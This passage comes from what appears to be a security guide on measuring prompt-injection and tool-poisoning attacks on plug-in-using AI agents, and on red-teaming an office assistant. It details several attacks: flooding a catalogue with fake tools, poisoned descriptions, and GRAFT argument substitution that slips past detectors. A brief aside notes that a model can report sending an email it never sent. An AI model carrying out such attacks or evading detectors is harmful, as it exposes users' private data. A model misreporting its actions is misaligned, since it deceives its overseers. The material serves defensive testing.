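The attacker can't see the catalogue or the search software, but has a set of typical requests and can publish up to a few hundred tools. A language model writes about 10,000 possible names and descriptions, each meant to suit a group of 20 requests. The attacker uses a separate search model to estimate how close each description is to each request, and repeatedly picks the description that covers the most requests not yet covered by five fake tools. Because one description can cover many requests, the attacker needs fewer fake tools.

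In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, an average of 145 fake tools per task, or 1.2% of the catalogue, filled all five search slots for 91% of requests. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini called a fake tool for about 95% of requests. Ten fakes filled every slot for only 61% of requests, but GPT-4o-mini still called one 81% of the time. The attack was weaker when the attacker guessed the number of slots wrong. When the search had ten slots, fakes designed for five filled all of them for 52% of requests.

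Jawad and Brunel tried six defences on GPT-4o with 100 fake tools:

| Defence | Fakes fill every slot | Model calls a fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword search combined with search by meaning | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Preferring varied results | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
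| At most two tools per publisher in the candidate set | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The filter found nothing because the fake descriptions contained no instructions. Preferring varied results more than halved the number of requests in which the model was offered only fakes, but the model still called a fake three times out of four, so a tester who counted only complete takeovers would have overestimated that defence. The limit per publisher worked best, but an attacker with a few accounts could get round it, so it needs a store in which false identities are hard to obtain.

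The fakes in the experiment did nothing when called, so the direct damage was that the user's task failed. In the office assistant, this would look like an ordinary fault. An employee who asked about tickets would get no useful answer and assume that the ticket system was down.

### Descriptions that are merely read

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs drew attention to an attack it called tool poisoning, in which an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the tool never runs. According to Sneh and colleagues' summary of the demonstration, a description from one MCP server could change how the model used other tools, letting an attacker read secrets and private messages and send them out. The attack could also start after installation, in what security researchers call a rug pull, where the server offers a harmless description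 for the user to approve and later replaces it with a malicious one.

The demonstration showed that tool poisoning was possible but did not measure how often it would work. To measure this, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MCPTox*, a benchmark that uses 353 genuine tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned tool to the list, sent the model a harmless request and recorded which tools it tried to call. An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the genuine tools to carry out the instruction in the poisoned description.

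The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model configurations. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on raised that model's rate to 27.1%, and the rate rose for all four sizes of Qwen3. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Their results include exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a rate of 34.3% compared with 61.8% for the less capable GPT-4o-mini.

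The models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned description. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool. The benchmark doesn't count this as a successful attack, but a company probably wouldn't regard it as safe.

Attacks written for other channels don't transfer well to plug-in descriptions. When the researchers moved malicious instructions from a benchmark of tool-output attacks into descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8B was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. The borrowed instructions contained only the action to take, without the condition for acting and the plausible reason that an effective poisoned description includes. A red team that pastes its email attacks into a plug-in description may therefore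 wrongly conclude that the application is safe.

Marking the malicious text as important raised the attack success rate slightly on average. But when the target was Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the aim was to change an argument, the same marking cut the success rate from 47.7% to 6.4%.

The benchmark recorded only the calls the model attempted, with no approval prompts or permission checks that might have stopped them. It didn't test defences either, but the researchers proposed scanning tool descriptions at registration, comparing each call with the user's request, and monitoring the model's reasoning.

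### The right plug-in with the wrong arguments

Changing an argument was the most successful of the three types of attack in MCPTox, with an average success rate of 46.7%. The model does what the user asked except for one detail, so it is less likely to detect the attack.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) focuses on this type and uses newer models. It assumes that the attacker publishes a copy of a useful tool and changes only its description, so a reviewer who checked only the code would find nothing wrong. The attacker knows the tool's parameters and can test descriptions on an agent, but can't see or change the real users' requests.

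A method called GRAFT finds up to five words in a tool's original description that relate to the targeted argument. A language model replaces them so that the attacker's value reads like ordinary documentation. The attacker tries the new description on invented requests and notes whether the agent picked the wrong tool, kept the user's value, substituted something close or did exactly what the attacker wanted. The language model uses this feedback to revise the text for up to 100 rounds. The final descriptions average only 70 tokens.

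The researchers counted a GRAFT attack as successful only if it also got past five detectors, including commercial scanners from Cisco and Snyk. Averaged over six models, GRAFT succeeded on 93.8% of 16 tasks from MCP Security Bench, 81.5% of 18 tasks from MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8% of 75 tasks selected from MCPTox. The first two benchmarks contributed so few tasks that each one accounts for about six percentage points. The MCPTox requests were harder to attack because the user had already given a specific value, such as a file name, which the description had to override.

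The MCPTox results are the best available evidence on newer models. GRAFT succeeded on 62.7% of MCPTox tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and on 72.0% with Qwen3.8-27B. An older attack, which adds an instruction marked as important, worked on Qwen3.8 about 77% of the time without defences, although the detectors caught every instance. We can't infer a trend by comparing these figures with the 2025 ones, because the tasks and the attacker's position differ, but they show that tool poisoning still works on newer models. The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

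GRAFT also succeeded nearly as often when the model's choices varied. On the MCPTox tasks with Qwen3.8 and no detectors, it succeeded 88.0% of the time at temperature zero and averaged 83.6% over three runs at temperature 0.7.

#### Would a length limit help?

Many earlier attacks need long descriptions, so limiting their length looks like a simple defence. One of these attacks, Climbing the Hill, uses a model trained by trial and error to write malicious text, and its descriptions were typically 40 times as long as ordinary ones. Dai and colleagues report that its success rate on MCP Security Bench fell from 81.2% to 31% when its descriptions had to be short.

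The drop appears to come from one model, Qwen3.8, and to compare all successes before the limit with only undetected successes after it. If we count only undetected successes both times, the fall is smaller, from 68.8% to 31%. The average over eight models fell from 72.7% to 45.5%. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the attack's success rate rose from 68.8% to 88% with short descriptions. A limit is still worth having because it barely inconveniences honest developers, but GRAFT was designed to work within one.

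#### Detectors and training against GRAFT

None of the five detectors flagged any GRAFT description on the two smaller benchmarks with Qwen3.8, and together they flagged 18.7% on MCPTox. They wrongly flagged at most 1.3% of ordinary descriptions. The evaluation excluded a sixth detector, DataSentinel, because it flagged 85.5% to 100% of ordinary ones. Tool descriptions read like instructions, so a detector that treats instructions as suspicious is useless for screening them.

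Adding three runtime defences helped somewhat. The first repeats the user's request after untrusted text, the second reruns the task with the request hidden to see whether the agent makes the same call, and the third uses another model to clean up arguments and results. With all three and the detectors in place, GRAFT's success rate on Qwen3.8 was 81.2%, 66.7% and 50.7% on the three benchmarks. The three defences were designed mainly for attacks that arrive in content such as emails, and they rely on the injected command conflicting with the user's request. GRAFT instead presents the attacker's value as the normal way to use the tool.

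Training the model worked better. The researchers used examples of GRAFT's own attacks to teach Qwen3.8 to prefer the call the user wanted. On new tasks, this cut GRAFT's success rate from 84.4% to 37.8% and also lowered the success rate of every other attack they tried. But the model's accuracy at choosing tools with harmless descriptions fell from 93.3% to 78.0%. An assistant that gets more than one in five ordinary choices wrong would probably annoy users enough that the company would turn the protection off.

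### From test catalogues to reviewed stores

All these studies put the malicious tool straight into the catalogue or the prompt. In Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT, the orchestrator can consider a malicious plug-in only after someone has published it and a user or administrator has installed it, which may never happen. An attack that succeeds 96% of the time in an experiment would therefore succeed at most 96% of the time, and only among people who have the plug-in installed.

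The small size of the test catalogues is a less serious problem than the use of unknown, interchangeable tools in many experiments. ToolHijacker and ToolFlood both worked in catalogues of around 10,000 tools, far more than most employees will ever install. But a model has a strong reason to choose a particular plug-in when a ChatGPT user asks for a property-listing app by name, or when a company has only one ticket system. ToolTweak's figures apply best to requests such as "What's the weather?", for which several plug-ins would do and the user has no preference.

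Flooding depends most on the kind of store. Jawad and Brunel aim it at open catalogues such as the official MCP Registry, where anyone with a free account can publish, and they exclude reviewed company catalogues from their results. An attacker who can't get hundreds of plug-ins approved might still get approval for one MCP server that offers many tools. It is unknown whether those tools could fill Copilot's five slots, because Copilot's search also gives priority to exact words in names, and nobody has published a test of it.

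Review would help most if reviewers could recognise a manipulative description. The most relevant evidence, from *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is mixed. In the paper's attack, the attacker publishes a skill and a ready-made prompt for people to copy. The skill's description and the prompt share phrases and unusual technical details, so they match closely, but neither tells the model to choose the skill. Across eight models, this raised the skill's share of selections from 15.2% to 63.5%.

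Human reviewers blocked this material in only 2.9% of their judgments, but blocked open instructions to choose the skill in 91.4%. Five language models acting as reviewers let the subtle version through 82.9% of the time and the open one 37.4% of the time. A store that reviews skills should therefore stop cruder attacks fairly well, including many poisoned descriptions like those from 2025, although the study didn't test any actual store's review process. A serious weakness of the subtle attack is that the victim must both install the skill and use the attacker's prompt.

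A review can also go out of date. An agent package that contains a fixed tool list keeps the description the reviewer saw, which protects against a rug pull. Microsoft's dynamic tool discovery lacks that protection and relies on automatic screening. GRAFT's results are a reason to test such screening with descriptions that contain no commands, although the study didn't include Microsoft's classifiers.

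Checking the publisher's identity doesn't fully prevent these attacks either, because attackers can steal a trusted identity. Jawad and Brunel point to npm, the main store for JavaScript packages, where in September 2025 a self-spreading program used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real owners' names. In May 2026, attackers took over the release system of one project on npm and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. These cases show that such thefts happen, but not that they are common. If the plug-in store limited each publisher to two places in the candidate set, one stolen account wouldn't be enough to flood the set, but it would be enough to change one argument, which takes only one plug-in.

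## What it means for an attack to work only some of the time

An attack success rate of 5% can describe a serious problem or a trivial one, depending on what the tester counted. The rate is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal under stated, fixed conditions. Changing the goal, what counts as one attempt, or the conditions gives a different rate for the same attack.

With the planted ticket, the goal could be to make the model draft an email, to make the orchestrator call the mail sender, or to get a salary file into the attacker's inbox. Each is harder than the one before, so its success rate is lower. An attempt could be a single run, or a ticket that stays open for a month while an employee's assistant reads it every morning. The test conditions include the model version, the catalogue, the employee's permissions, the wording of the question and the approval settings.

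*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the hijacking scenario as its unit, in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an attack. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes the malicious task, so drafting an email without sending it counts as a failure.

### Three chances multiplied together

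When an attack depends on one plug-in, its success rate is the product of three chances:

p = P(candidate) × P(called, if a candidate) × P(harm, if called)

Suppose the goal is to send the salary file to an outside address, and one attempt is one full run of "What tickets are assigned to me?" with the planted ticket in the system. The mail sender becomes a candidate in 40% of runs, and the orchestrator calls it in 25% of those. Half of those calls deliver the file, and the rest fail because the address is wrong or the employee rejects the request for approval. The attack success rate is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

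The second and third chances apply only to runs that got past the previous step. A tester who measures them in another setting can't simply multiply the results. For example, a question that mentions email may make the mail sender more likely both to be a candidate and to be called.

Knowing the three parts helps a tester predict the effect of a change. If an employee's question always makes the mail sender a candidate, the rate rises from 5% to 12.5%, even though the model is no easier to fool. The tester can also tell which repair would help. A better search filter lowers the first chance and a more resistant model lowers the second, which is why ToolHijacker needed a separate half of its description for each.

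### Twenty runs without a success

If an attack has a 5% chance of success on each run, the chance that twenty independent runs all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A tester who does twenty full runs will therefore miss the attack more than a third of the time.

A tester who has seen no successes can still work out how high the rate might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

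p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n, which is easier to remember.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An attack that fails in all twenty test runs could still plausibly have a success rate as high as 14%, since an attack with that rate would fail twenty times in a row 5% of the time. Further failures lower this upper bound but never bring it to zero.

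### An attacker who can try again

An attacker needs only one success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tried the same attack 20 times would see no successes about two times in three.

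Further attempts may require no further work from the attacker. If a planted ticket stays open for twenty working days and the employee asks about tickets once a day, the attacker gets twenty attempts from one submission. With a 5% success rate per run, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

### When the attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. This is often untrue of real applications, because whatever stopped an attack the first time may still be there the second time.

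Suppose half of all deployments are immune, perhaps because an administrator has removed the mail sender, and the attack succeeds 10% of the time in the others. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. But if an attacker picks one deployment at random and makes all 50 attempts there, the chance is only about 50%, because the attack can't work in half of the deployments and almost always succeeds at least once in the others (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is over 99%).

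An attacker who instead tries 50 different random deployments once each has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. The average success rate is therefore a fair guide to an attack spread across many deployments, but a poor guide to repeated attempts on one company. The average can also mislead a tester, because 300 failures in an immune deployment are no evidence about another company's deployment, where the attack works one time in ten.

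### Twenty-five attempts in January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, published an early government measurement of repeated attack attempts in January 2025. It tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public test framework with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools.

The institute looked at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. The attacks' average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

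If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the average success rate to almost 100%. Instead, about a fifth of the attacks still failed. CAISI reported that success rates varied widely between tasks and that repetition changed the individual rates significantly, as we would expect if some combinations of task and attack almost never worked.

Better attacks made a bigger difference than more attempts. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the American team wrote new attacks for this model and tested them on user tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. The new attacks were written for the office environment but also worked in the other three. Someone who had repeated only the old attack would have learned very little about how vulnerable the agent was.

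### Repeated attempts in recent system cards

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, show that repeated attempts at an attack aren't always independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% within ten, which is fairly close, but 99% within 100. The actual figure was lower because the easy cases were broken early and most of the hard ones withstood all 100 attempts.

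Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has newer figures from Gray Swan's current benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The benchmark contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, which Gray Swan picked because they worked on several models. The table shows how often an attacker found a successful attack within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
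|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

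The tool-use scenarios are the most relevant to an office assistant that calls plug-ins. Fable 5.1's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 0.0% in these scenarios, 0.3% in coding, and 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen. This is a big improvement on 2025 models. But the attacks were fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

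Anthropic therefore also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. In the coding and screen tests, Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. A separate browser test applies attacks developed against an older model, ten times per scenario. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, so we can calculate how many scenarios would have had at least one if the successes had been spread evenly across them.

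| Test, without prompt-injection safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to fall | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 27 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 |
| Opus 5, screen | 0.18% | 4 of 14 | 1 |

In every row, attacks succeeded in fewer scenarios than they would have if the successes had been spread evenly. In the last row, Shade succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five successes were in the same scenario. A tester who had left out that scenario would have reported that Opus 5 resisted every attack.

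Part of the clustering in Fable 5.1's coding results occurs because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request. In this test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined rate of 9.26% therefore reflects Opus 4.8 almost entirely.

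With 369 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 0.8%. Gray Swan also tried a stronger version of Shade, which failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, giving an upper bound of about 0.1%. These bounds are somewhat too low because many attempts came from the same few scenarios. The requests that reached Fable 5.1 were also the ones the classifiers hadn't blocked, so they may have differed in kind from the blocked requests.

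### Is an attack that rarely works a vulnerability?

A security team with limited time might reasonably want to set aside an attack that succeeds once in fifty attempts. The argument for doing so rests on five premises:

1. The attack succeeds in only a small share of attempts.
2. An attacker gets only a few attempts at each target.
3. There are few targets.
4. A success does little harm, or harm that the company can undo.
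5. Someone will notice the failed attempts and stop the attacker.

If all five are true, the expected harm is small and the team can work on something else, but any of them could be false.

A low success rate may only mean that nobody has yet written a better attack, because the rate measures one attack rather than the application's vulnerability. With no prompt-injection safeguards in place, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts in the coding test, while the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a highly permissive threat model, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom have that advantage, but the gap is large enough that it still matters.

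Retries undermine the second premise. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time, and a planted document may be read 50 times without any further effort by the attacker. Retrying helps less when the attempts aren't independent, and some systems will resist every attempt. A company can't assume its own system is one of these unless it knows what is protecting it.

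The third premise fails when an attacker can send the same text to many people. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 5%, the attacker can expect about 50 victims. At 0.1%, the expected number is one, whether or not the attempts are independent, and if they are, there is a 63% chance of at least one victim. An attack can therefore be profitable even if each person receives only one attempt and few attempts succeed.

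How much a successful attack matters depends on its goal. A company can cancel a meeting that an attacker put in someone's calendar, but it can't take back a leaked salary file. CAISI argued in relation to its own five tasks that a low success rate for stealing a large amount of data is no reason to disregard the possibility. Suppose leaking the salary file would cost a company £2 million and a stray calendar entry would cost £10. A file attack that works 0.1% of the time then has an expected cost of £2,000 per attempt, compared with £5 for a calendar attack that works half the time.

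Detection gives the argument its best support. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be caught. If each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting someone who stops the attack, the chance that an attacker with unlimited attempts succeeds first is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 2% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is 17%, compared with near certainty without monitoring. If d is only 1%, the chance is 67%. Monitoring can therefore make a likely success unlikely, but only if failed attempts are visible.

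Many failed attacks go unnoticed. When a model ignores a ticket planted by an attacker, the trace looks like that of any other question about tickets. If the attacker sends one email to each of a thousand companies, no company sees a pattern. Even an alarm that detects every attempt comes too late if the first attempt succeeds and its effects can't be reversed.

A low success rate justifies dismissing some attacks, such as one that needs the victim to paste in a strange prompt and can only move a meeting. For other attacks, it may be a reason to fix something else first, but it isn't a reason to deny that the flaw exists. Security engineers have long treated race conditions as vulnerabilities, even though exploiting one requires two operations to happen in just the right order, which may take thousands of attempts.

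AI developers seem to accept that even attacks that rarely succeed are a risk to their own products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

### The 50% rule in OpenAI's bug bounty

A company that runs a bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, so it has to decide how often an attack must work to earn a payment. When OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, it asked for prompt injections that reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it either do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time", so the attack with a 5% success rate in the example would not qualify.

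The rule makes sense for the people who check the reports. If an attack works half the time, someone who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. If it works 5% of the time, they would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. A programme that accepted such attacks would also receive many reports of chance results.

But the rule is a condition for payment and doesn't define what counts as a risk. In this programme, OpenAI accepts reports of meaningful abuse or safety risks even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The 50% figure appears only under third-party prompt injection. Another category covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents that aren't listed elsewhere. It requires plausible and material harm but has no percentage.

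OpenAI's announcement also doesn't define an attempt, and whether an attack qualifies can depend on that definition. The salary-file attack works in 5% of full runs, 12.5% of runs in which the mail sender is already a candidate, and 50% of calls to the mail sender. A researcher might also find a question that makes the first two steps almost certain. The attack would then qualify in that setting, although most employees would never ask it.

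Ten runs aren't enough to show whether an attack works at least half the time. An attack with a true success rate of 40% succeeds in at least five of ten runs 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% succeeds in fewer than five about 17% of the time.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that issues must be consistently reproducible and that researchers may attack only test accounts they own. The second rule protects real users, but it means the reported success rate comes from accounts the researcher set up. A test account with two linked apps and no memories may be much easier or harder to attack than one an employee has used for a year.

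The 50% rule concerns how often an attack works when repeated, but OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) tested whether one attack works across different questions. Researchers had to find a single prompt that got ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical safety.

### Two success rates for the same model

Success rates from different tests can differ even when the model and the number of attempts are the same, so the common practice of comparing them directly can mislead. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted Anthropic's figures for Gray Swan's benchmark, in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, Anthropic gave 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts.

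Opus 5's higher rate in September doesn't show that the model had become weaker, because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported, and the tests now included the fallback to older models. In the September test, Fable 5.1's risk was nearly four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing Fable 5.1's 1.0% in September with Opus 5's 2.0% in July would make the reduction look like only half.

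The ranking of two models can even reverse from one test to another. In July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, about three times the rate for Opus 5. In September's coding test with Shade, attacks succeeded in 7 of 40 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and in 27 against Opus 5. The fallback to Opus 4.8 may account for part of that gap, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5.

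An attack's success rate also depends on the setting in which the model encounters it. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. The 78.6% figure matches 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's September test of the same kind had 14. If the February test did too, a different outcome in one scenario would have moved the result by about seven percentage points. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reported that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness in Gray Swan's benchmark also appeared when it operated a computer through its screen.

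Safeguards can reduce an attack's measured success rate to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent had succeeded in 129 scenarios. In September's browser test, which had 110 scenarios, 2.09% of attempts succeeded with the safeguards off and none succeeded with them on. Only the second September figure describes the product people use, because Anthropic's Claude Cowork never runs with all those safeguards off.

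Some tests also exclude attempts in which the model never encounters the attack. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, an attempt counted only if the model opened the page with the planted text. The rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4% of the attacks it encountered. To apply such a figure to an office assistant, a tester has to multiply it by the chance that the assistant reads the planted ticket. With the same model, an orchestrator that rarely fetches outsiders' text would then have a lower rate than one that fetches it all the time.

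Comparisons between companies are harder still. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models ran without safeguards designed for prompt injection, while Anthropic understood that other companies' models ran on their public services, which may have had them. The scores therefore don't measure the models alone, though this difference probably doesn't explain Claude's large lead, since any extra protection would have helped its competitors.

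Outside that benchmark, developers publish few comparable results. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that only one of four large developers, Anthropic, reported how attack success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5 from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, Meta used 97 AgentDojo tasks, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3. A company choosing a model for its office assistant can't rank these developers by their published rates. It would have to run the same attacks on each model with the company's own plug-ins and safeguards in place.

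## How to test a system whose choice of plug-in varies

To find out how much harm a planted ticket could do, a company has to test its own assistant, with its own plug-ins, accounts and settings. The test should show what the ticket can make the assistant do once the assistant reads it, and how often the assistant reads it in ordinary use. The example in this section applies one test procedure to an office assistant with six plug-ins, and all its results are invented.

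### The catalogue, the account and the goal

The red team starts by listing every plug-in in the catalogue, whether or not anyone uses it, and what each can reach.

| Plug-in | What it can reach | Possible use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | All open tickets, including those from customers | Brings in planted text |
| Mail search | The employee's mailbox | Brings in planted text, reads private mail |
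| Document search | Every file the employee may open | Reads private files |
| Web reader | Any public page | Brings in planted text, sends data out in addresses |
| Mail sender | Any address, inside or outside the company | Sends data out |
| Calendar | The employee's calendar | Creates false meetings |

Developers may already have labelled their plug-ins. OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guide for developers whose tools connect to ChatGPT, recommends a read-only label for tools that never change anything or send data outside the conversation. The red team should check these labels, since a plug-in that reads web pages may be wrongly labelled read-only.

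The team then creates a test employee with finance department permissions and puts a fake salary file where that employee can open it. The attack succeeds if the file reaches, within an hour, an outside mailbox that the team controls. The team allows a full hour because some leaks, such as ReLeak's file route, happen after the chat ends. The most obvious attack route is ticket search, then document search, then the mail sender.

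In this example, nobody has to approve the calls. If the mail sender required approval, the team would count the runs that reached the approval prompt and decide in advance what the test employee would click, because software that always clicks "allow" simulates a very careless employee.

### Keeping the conditions the same

For every run, the team records the date and time, the model version, the visible settings, the full plug-in descriptions in the order they appear, the linked accounts, the stored memories and any earlier turns of the conversation. If the product shows the candidate set, the team saves it with each trace.

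Most runs should start in a new conversation so that earlier context can't influence the planner. Microsoft tells Copilot Studio builders to do this by pressing the plus sign in the test window. But a test of how history affects the choice of plug-in needs several messages in one conversation, with no reset between them.

The planted text has to be searchable before a run starts, and a search index may take a while to pick up a new file. If a run starts too early, the assistant can't find the planted ticket, and the result will look like a successful defence. Microsoft's *Authoring Tests* explains how to write tests for RAMPART, a framework for testing AI agents that Microsoft released in May 2026. The guide includes a step that waits until the planted content is ready and another that restores the original content afterwards. The team also has to delete any email that a run has sent before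 it starts the next one.

### What the assistant calls when nobody is attacking

The team needs to know which plug-ins the assistant normally calls to recognise an unusual call. OpenAI recommends a set of test prompts for this. Direct prompts name the product or data source, indirect prompts describe only the result the user wants, and negative prompts ask for something another tool should handle. The developer writes down the expected behaviour for each prompt, then records which tool the model selects and what arguments it passes.

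OpenAI designed the set to help developers improve their descriptions, but a red team can use it almost unchanged. Here, the team writes ten prompts of each type for ticket search and runs each prompt ten times.

| Type | Example | Called ticket search | Called the mail sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Search the ticket system for my open tickets" | 98 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Indirect | "What's waiting for me?" | 70 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
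| Negative | "What meetings do I have today?" | 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

Developers usually summarise such results as precision and recall. Recall is the share of runs needing the tool in which the system called it, here 168 out of 200, or 84%. Precision is the share of calls to the tool that were appropriate, here 168 out of 180, or 93%.

A developer would probably be happy with these scores, but a red team should examine the 12 calls after negative prompts, because they mean that an employee who only asks about meetings can still expose the assistant to a planted ticket. The red team should also examine the single call to the mail sender, since nobody asked for an email. If such calls become common once the ticket is in place, the ticket is the likely cause.

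The prompt set contains no attacks, so even a perfect score would not show how the model reacts to planted instructions. It also covers only the wordings that someone thought of. The team should therefore collect some real questions from employees and reword them, especially short or vague ones, which produce the most varied plug-in choices.

### What counts as a successful attack

The assistant's reply is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. Microsoft describes a problem with declarative agents in which a third API call completes but the user sees no reply. If the company's assistant were a declarative agent, this problem could hide the attack, whose third call sends the salary file. A tester who discarded runs without a reply as errors might discard the runs that leaked the file.

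A tester who trusts the model's reply can also make the opposite mistake and report a leak that didn't happen. A model can write that it has sent an email when it never called the mail sender.

The trace shows whether the assistant made a call, and the arguments show where the email was meant to go, but only the outside mailbox shows whether the file arrived. The team should check all three, because a mismatch can reveal another fault. For instance, if the file arrives but the trace contains no call to the mail sender, the file left by a route the team wasn't watching.

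RAMPART has three settings for how much a test can observe: the reply alone, the reply and tool calls, or the reply, tool calls and side effects such as web requests. Microsoft warns that an empty list of calls means "no observations", not "nothing happened". If only the reply is visible, RAMPART's check for a particular tool call always returns "not detected", even if the agent called the tool. A team that chose the wrong check could therefore get a perfect result from an insecure assistant.

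Some goals are harder to judge, such as whether a summary reveals too much about a colleague, so testers often use a second model as a scorer. In *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an August 2025 episode of the Talk Python podcast, Roman Lutz of Microsoft's AI red team warned against relying on a scorer that is right only 80% of the time. Suppose an attack succeeds in 9 of 300 runs, and the scorer misjudges a fifth of both the successes and the failures. It would flag about seven of the successes and about 58 of the failures as successes, so a 3% success rate would look like 22%.

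Microsoft's red team combines several scorers and has people decide unclear cases. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* describes how PyRIT measures agreement between a scorer and humans using Krippendorff's alpha, where a value below 0.6 means weak agreement. The salary-file test doesn't need a scorer, since a simple program can check whether the file is in the mailbox.

### Forcing the call

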